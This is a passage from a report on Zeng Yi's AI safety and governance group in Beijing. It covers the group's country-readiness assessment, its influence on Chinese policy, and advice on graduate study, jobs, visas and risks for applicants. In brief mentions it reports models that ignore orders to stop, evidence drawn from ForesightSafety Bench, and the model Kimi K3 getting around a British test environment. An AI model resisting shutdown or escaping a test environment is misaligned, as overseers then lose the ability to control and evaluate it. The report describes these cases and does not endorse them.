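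They find substantial harm already in the first two areas and growing harm in the third. They see little real-world exposure to the last so far, but think its consequences could be very severe. Their advice on superintelligence is stronger than anything in the national framework's principles. They write that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee that such a system would stay controllable, and that research, development and use should proceed cautiously until developers have established adequate safety. Some of their evidence on models that ignore orders to stop comes from ForesightSafety Bench, so the team's technical work informs its policy work.

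The group also assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. They rated each country on 22 indicators in six dimensions. The table gives the share of ratings that showed "relatively stable arrangements", and the weakest indicator in each dimension.

| Dimension | Stable arrangements | Weakest indicator (countries with stable arrangements) |
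|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and implementation (7 of 24) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment (5) |
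| Accountability | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

Many countries therefore have standards and coordinating bodies, but few can limit a dangerous deployment or share news of an incident quickly. The finding is useful, but the method favours countries that publish a lot, and the poorest group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The paper warns against reading the results as a ranking.

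Its incident figures also need care. The 2026 report counts about 2,700 incidents and hazards for 2024, while the 2025 report gives more than 7,900 incidents for the same year. Both use the same monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The earlier figure came through the AGILE index, which Zeng's group produces to compare AI governance between countries. The two reports may count different things, or the OECD may have changed its methods. The 2026 report cautions that growth in media records is not the same as growth in incidents.

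The 2026 report calls military AI an important part of AI safety governance but leaves it out as outside its research focus. It therefore does not assess autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command, even though Zeng holds two posts in military AI. The omission may have made agreement easier among so many companies and foreign experts.

The 2025 predecessor, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, is more of a political blueprint. It proposes a global AI safety platform with a UN General Assembly mandate and some oversight powers. The platform would be modelled partly on the UN's climate panel, peer review of nuclear safety and the World Health Organization's emergency rules. The paper also proposes matching the level of talks to the level of risk, with experts handling routine problems and senior leaders the gravest ones.

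The blueprint follows official Chinese policy closely. It criticises export controls and exclusive "small cliques" of countries. China's foreign ministry had already backed discussions on an international AI institution under the UN in October 2023. On this subject, the group seems to elaborate on the government's position more than change it.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also launched AIR Net in 2025 under the Alliance of International Science Organizations, which works in countries covered by China's Belt and Road programme. AIR Net has 30 expert members. Of these, 22 are at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong, and the others include researchers from Germany, Brazil and Russia. In its opening statement, the network asks researchers to turn their findings into policy advice and to warn of risks early, but it proposes no specific policy. Several members also contributed to the World Internet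 Conference reports, so fewer people are involved than the number of networks suggests.

### How much influence do they have?

The best evidence that this circle has reached China's leaders is a change in official language. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took this as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA might be shaping the leadership's thinking.

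The language has since become firmer. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". He repeated the list from 2025, added laws and regulations to it, and said that AI must always be under human control. TC260 put nearly the same sentence into Framework 3.0 two months later. Xue's committee had demanded constant human control in its norms five years earlier.

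That sequence is suggestive, but other causes could explain it. Human control is an obvious demand for any government to make, and events have given Chinese officials their own reasons to worry. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a British test environment in August 2026. In September, China's minister of state security warned that advanced American models threatened the country's critical infrastructure.

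Singer and colleagues thought the government backed CnAISDA mainly to get a place in international discussions, and that people worried about catastrophic risk were a minority in Chinese AI policy, where economic growth came first. They also noted that the network had not yet led to rigorous safety testing of Chinese models.

By September 2026 China had more detailed rules, but they rest on a more optimistic view than Zeng's. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents must be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes the prevailing view among policymakers as being that AI is powerful but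 governable.

Zeng thinks nobody yet knows how to govern a superintelligence. Officials have adopted the warning about loss of control, but they treat it as a danger that monitoring, emergency plans and good rules can manage. His circle has probably helped make the subject respectable in Beijing, but there is little sign that it has persuaded the government to slow down or restrict the most advanced AI. A better test of its influence may come soon, because a senior foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law. Mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities, or limits on work towards superintelligence, would be much stronger evidence of influence than officials using the same language as Zeng's circle.

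## What do they offer a researcher, and how does one get in?

Newcomers can work on language-model safety, brain-inspired AI or AI governance within one closely linked team, but the institutes publish very little about how to join. Graduate study is the best-documented route, because students appear regularly on the team's papers. Beijing-AISI has no easily found vacancy notice, so most applicants will have to write to the group to ask about terms that a job advertisement would normally include.

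### Graduate study

A student who joins through CASIA takes a master's or doctorate at UCAS and works at the institute under one of its supervisors. Chinese applicants for a master's normally need either a good result in the national entrance examination, held each December, or a recommendation from their undergraduate university. Foreigners apply separately. They may be able to get funding from the Alliance of International Science Organizations, which has supported foreign graduate students at UCAS and is the body under which Zeng launched AIR Net. CASIA's graduate office can confirm the current requirements, stipend and deadline.

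The most useful precedent for a foreigner is Ammar Younas, the group's first international doctoral student, who could explain how admission and funding worked and how much Chinese was needed for daily life in the group. The team writes many of its papers in English, but its courses and meetings may be in Chinese. Younas's case alone doesn't show that the group regularly takes foreign students.

Zeng's chair at Renmin University makes it harder to predict who would supervise a student. A CASIA student needs a formal supervisor at CASIA, and if Zeng has left, it would have to be someone else, perhaps Zhao Feifei or Zhao Dongcheng. The chair might also offer a second way in, through a doctorate at Renmin. An applicant should get the supervisor's name and institution in writing before accepting a place.

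### Postdoctoral and staff posts

Beijing's science commission publishes lists of "research assistant" posts several times a year. The term includes postdoctoral researchers, laboratory technicians and finance assistants, according to a May 2026 notice from nine Chinese state bodies, one of them the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The lists are therefore a sensible place to look for jobs at both CASIA and Beijing-AISI.

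The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission publishes lists of research assistant posts. Neither CASIA nor Beijing-AISI is among the research institutes in its first list for 2025, *2025年北京市科研助理岗位开发及发布情况汇总表（第一批）* (2025), or in its second. The commission has issued at least five lists in 2026, and applicants can search these for 自动化研究所 (CASIA) and 北京前瞻人工智能安全与治理研究院 (Beijing-AISI).

Two comparable employers do appear, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in the first list and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence in the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's second list. Their terms give a rough idea of what Beijing-AISI might want.

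| Post in 2025 | Openings | Minimum degree | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIGAI researcher | 3 | Doctorate | Papers in leading journals or conferences; excellent spoken and written Chinese and English |
| BIGAI research engineer | 5 | Master's | Machine learning and programming; ability to read technical English |
| BIGAI software engineer | 2 | Bachelor's | Linux and C++ |
| Zhongguancun assistant researcher | 4 | Doctorate | Several recent papers at top venues, or work on a major project |
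| Zhongguancun assistant research engineer | 3 | Master's | The same |
| Zhongguancun AI strategy analyst | 2 | Bachelor's | Graduation in 2025; some grasp of AI; research and writing skills |

Neither BIGAI nor the Zhongguancun institute states its pay. BIGAI accepts graduates from anywhere in China, while the Zhongguancun institute wants "Beijing" graduates, which usually means people whose household registration was in the city before university. It also requires its researchers and engineers to love the motherland, be loyal to the people and have a clean record. A foreigner could hardly meet those terms. Beijing-AISI may be more open because it works internationally, but applicants may want to ask early whether a post has a registration or nationality condition.

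Age can matter too. Two other Beijing institutes in the first list, one in quantum science and one in stem cells, want postdocs who are 35 or younger and finished their doctorates in about the last three years. Such limits are common in China, so an older applicant may do better to ask about a staff post.

Openings are easier to find in parts of the Academy outside Zeng's group. In the same list, the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology sought 47 "special research assistants", an early-career post for people with doctorates, in fields that included algorithm security and trustworthy AI. Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Prospective PhD or Postdoctoral Researcher in AI Security* (2026) advertises for doctoral students and postdocs at the Academy's Computer Network Information Center. Foreigners can apply in English until 28 June 2027.

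### Visits, partner institutions and CnAISDA

An intern or visitor would probably have to arrange a stay with the group individually. One of the ethics centre's foreign fellows could introduce them, especially Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, who runs two programmes with Zeng. Another possibility is to spend a year or two at Peking University's Yenching Academy, which teaches its master's degree in English and where Zeng lectured in 2025. A student there could meet the group before committing to a doctorate.

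Among the Key Laboratory's partners, Beijing Normal University recruits most openly. In the university's *Open positions*, its College of Artificial Intelligence invites young researchers from China and abroad to apply. The priority fields include machine learning, language processing, and AI inspired by cognitive science and neuroscience. The last of these is close to the BrainCog Lab's approach. The college is separate from the psychology group of Liu Chao, the Key Laboratory's deputy director, so a job there would not by itself bring someone into the Key Laboratory. A psychologist would do better to write to Liu.

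Beijing-AISI's company partners are a less direct route. Ascend Innovation, apparently one of these partners, offered posts for a video editor and a delivery engineer in the second 2025 list, but neither involves research. RealAI is more promising for safety work, but it is a private company, and an employee there might never meet Zeng's team.

CnAISDA invites people to register interest through an opportunities board for effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. *Expression of Interest to join* offers volunteering, internships or research collaboration in Beijing, and states no requirements, pay or deadline. A second version of *Expression of Interest to join* promises competitive pay, but the board labels that text as AI-generated, and the text gets the organisation's name wrong. The promise is unreliable, particularly as CnAISDA had no apparent staff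 or budget of its own in mid-2025. An applicant should find out which member institution would host and pay them.

A researcher working on US–China cooperation there will also probably make slow progress. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of the network cites the uncertain future of its American counterpart, a US administration more interested in AI's opportunities than its dangers, and hawkish attitudes in both countries.

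Whichever route they choose, applicants should put these questions to the group:

- Which institution would sign the contract or admit the student, and who would supervise the work each week?
- What are the pay, contract length, housing support and chances of renewal?
- Which language do people use in meetings, and which documents must be in Chinese?
- Does the post have limits on age, nationality or household registration?
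- Who approves papers, public talks and contact with foreign organisations?
- Where did the last five students or employees to leave go next?

### What junior people do

Junior researchers seem to get real responsibility, judging by the author lists. Zeng is first author of only one of the five papers that present the team's main safety work from 2024 to 2026, the argument for co-alignment. Tong Haibo is first author of the empathy experiment and joint first author of ForesightSafety Bench, and Shen Guobin led the two conference papers on jailbreaks and stress. A doctoral student can therefore hope to leave with first-author papers that foreign employers recognise.

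Zhao Dongcheng is second author of both of Shen's papers, and Zhao Feifei is co-first author of the benchmark paper. Researchers at this middle level may do much of the daily supervision, since Zeng runs several institutions and often speaks in public. It would help an applicant to talk to them as well as to Zeng.

Researchers get less individual credit on large projects. Most of the probable students on ForesightSafety Bench are in the middle of a long author list, where an outsider can't tell who designed a test and who only ran it. Junior people can do governance work too, as the UCAS contributors did on the World Internet Conference's 2026 report. An engineering job doesn't have to rule out policy work, since Lu Enmeng, a research engineer, worked on both that report and the empathy experiment.

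These papers are a small and favourable sample. They leave out students who published little or dropped out, and they don't show where people went afterwards. Applicants can learn some of this by looking up the later affiliations of former co-authors and writing to two or three of them.

### The 80,000 Hours guidance

The most detailed career advice in English is *China-related AI safety and governance* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. The 2026 version lists Beijing-AISI among think tanks and university departments that work on AI governance. Its separate list of technical safety labs includes groups at Peking, Tsinghua, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, but not Beijing-AISI or CASIA.

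That classification understates the technical work. Someone who wants to test models or build defences against jailbreaks could do so in Zeng's group. But the classification matters when reading the guide's advice on qualifications, which concerns governance posts. The strongest candidates for these posts have studied at a top Chinese university such as Peking, Tsinghua or Renmin. Employers typically prefer a first degree in computer science, AI or electronic engineering to one in the humanities, and a postgraduate degree in public policy also helps.

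80,000 Hours finds that few jobs formally require citizenship, apart from those that need a security clearance. Citizenship matters most in work close to the Chinese government, which 80,000 Hours says includes governance research at state-backed think tanks. It matters less for technical jobs, where Chinese companies and academic labs have recently tried to attract more foreigners, and for jobs in China–Western coordination, where a mix of nationalities can help. Strong Chinese and familiarity with the culture make a large difference for any job in China.

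By this reasoning, a foreign engineer has a better chance at Beijing-AISI than a foreign policy analyst, unless the analyst's work is mainly international, such as helping with AIR Net or the World Internet Conference reports.

The guide says the typical person working on China–Western coordination will probably have little impact, because success depends on being in the right place when important decisions are made and on the problem being solvable at all. It still recommends the path to people with an unusually good fit, since the rare successes could matter a great deal. It describes its research as a "shallow investigation", and its estimate that about 100 people work on such coordination dates from 2021. It is a useful directory and a reasonable first opinion, but it gives no inside account of Beijing-AISI.

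### Visas

China introduced the K visa in October 2025 for young foreigners in science and technology. It is meant to allow longer and more flexible stays than other visas, and applicants do not need an invitation from a Chinese employer. This could help someone who wants to visit several labs before choosing one.

The visa may not be enough for a salaried job. The government's announcement mentioned exchanges in education, culture, science and technology, and related business activity, but not ordinary employment. 80,000 Hours describes the visa more broadly, as a way for foreign professionals to work in China. A foreigner with an offer from CASIA or Beijing-AISI should ask whether the institute will also obtain a work permit, and should check the age and degree requirements with the nearest Chinese embassy. Degree students normally need a student visa.

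### Costs and risks

Much in this group depends on Zeng, including its research agenda and its standing abroad. A new director at CASIA might care less about brain-inspired alignment, and a student halfway through a doctorate could lose a supervisor. The mid-level researchers offer some protection, as do skills that other employers want. Experience in testing language models would transfer more easily than experience with the group's own theory of machine empathy.

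Independence is a second concern. Most Chinese think tanks and university departments have some government affiliation. 80,000 Hours counts this as an advantage because it shortens the path from research to policy, but it also makes public criticism of the state risky. Zeng's frequent warnings about extinction suggest that the group has real freedom to discuss dangers from the technology itself.

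However, a researcher who wants to study state surveillance or Chinese military AI critically will probably have to do it elsewhere. The group's 2025 blueprint kept close to official policy, and its 2026 report left out military AI. This evidence is circumstantial and does not show that anyone has blocked a paper.

Spending time at a Chinese state institute can also make it harder to get a job in a Western government. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has suggested that a long stay in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make it harder to get an American security clearance. 80,000 Hours adds, based only on conversations, that even a visit might exclude someone from some Western government jobs. It expects more difficulty for people who worked at organisations affiliated with the Chinese government, as Beijing-AISI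 and CASIA both are, than for those who reported from China for foreign media.

The evidence is mixed. The Boren Awards, an American programme for future federal employees, list China as a preferred country for study. Only a small fraction of jobs at the American think tanks the guide recommends are likely to need a security clearance. The risk is serious for someone set on national security work and much smaller for an academic.

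Chinese nationals face different obstacles. The United States has increased its scrutiny of Chinese researchers' backgrounds, and Britain has required security vetting for Chinese postgraduates in AI and other sensitive subjects since September 2020. In China, more than six months of study abroad may disqualify a citizen from some police and judicial administration posts.

Trade restrictions are the easiest of these risks to check. 80,000 Hours lists the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Huawei, SenseTime and Z.ai among the organisations that the United States restricts. Zeng used to direct an ethics centre at the Beijing Academy, but that connection alone does not extend the restrictions to CASIA or Beijing-AISI. The closer link to a restricted organisation is Beijing-AISI's partner, Ascend Innovation, which shares the name "Ascend" with Huawei's AI chips. An applicant should ask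 who owns Ascend Innovation and what it supplies.

Applicants should search the US Department of Commerce's free Consolidated Screening List for the English and Chinese names of CASIA, Beijing-AISI, Renmin University and the Key Laboratory's two university partners. They should do this shortly before signing anything, because the lists it covers change. A listing mainly limits the supply of American technology to an organisation and does not in itself forbid joint papers. But American universities and companies may avoid a listed organisation, and past work there could complicate a later clearance or a sensitive project.

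### Other employers in China

Four other organisations would suit some applicants better:

- Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab fits someone who wants to do technical alignment research on current language models, using ideas close to those of Western safety groups.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory suits an engineer who wants to test advanced models at a larger state-backed institution, since IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by an American think tank, lists technical research, evaluations and international cooperation among its roles.
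- Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance is the better choice for a policy researcher with good Chinese, because its dean, Xue Lan, has chaired the national expert committee on AI governance and I-AIIG has its own postdocs and doctoral students.
- Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that explains Chinese and foreign AI safety work to each other, suits a bilingual generalist who prefers writing, translation and organising dialogues to academic research.
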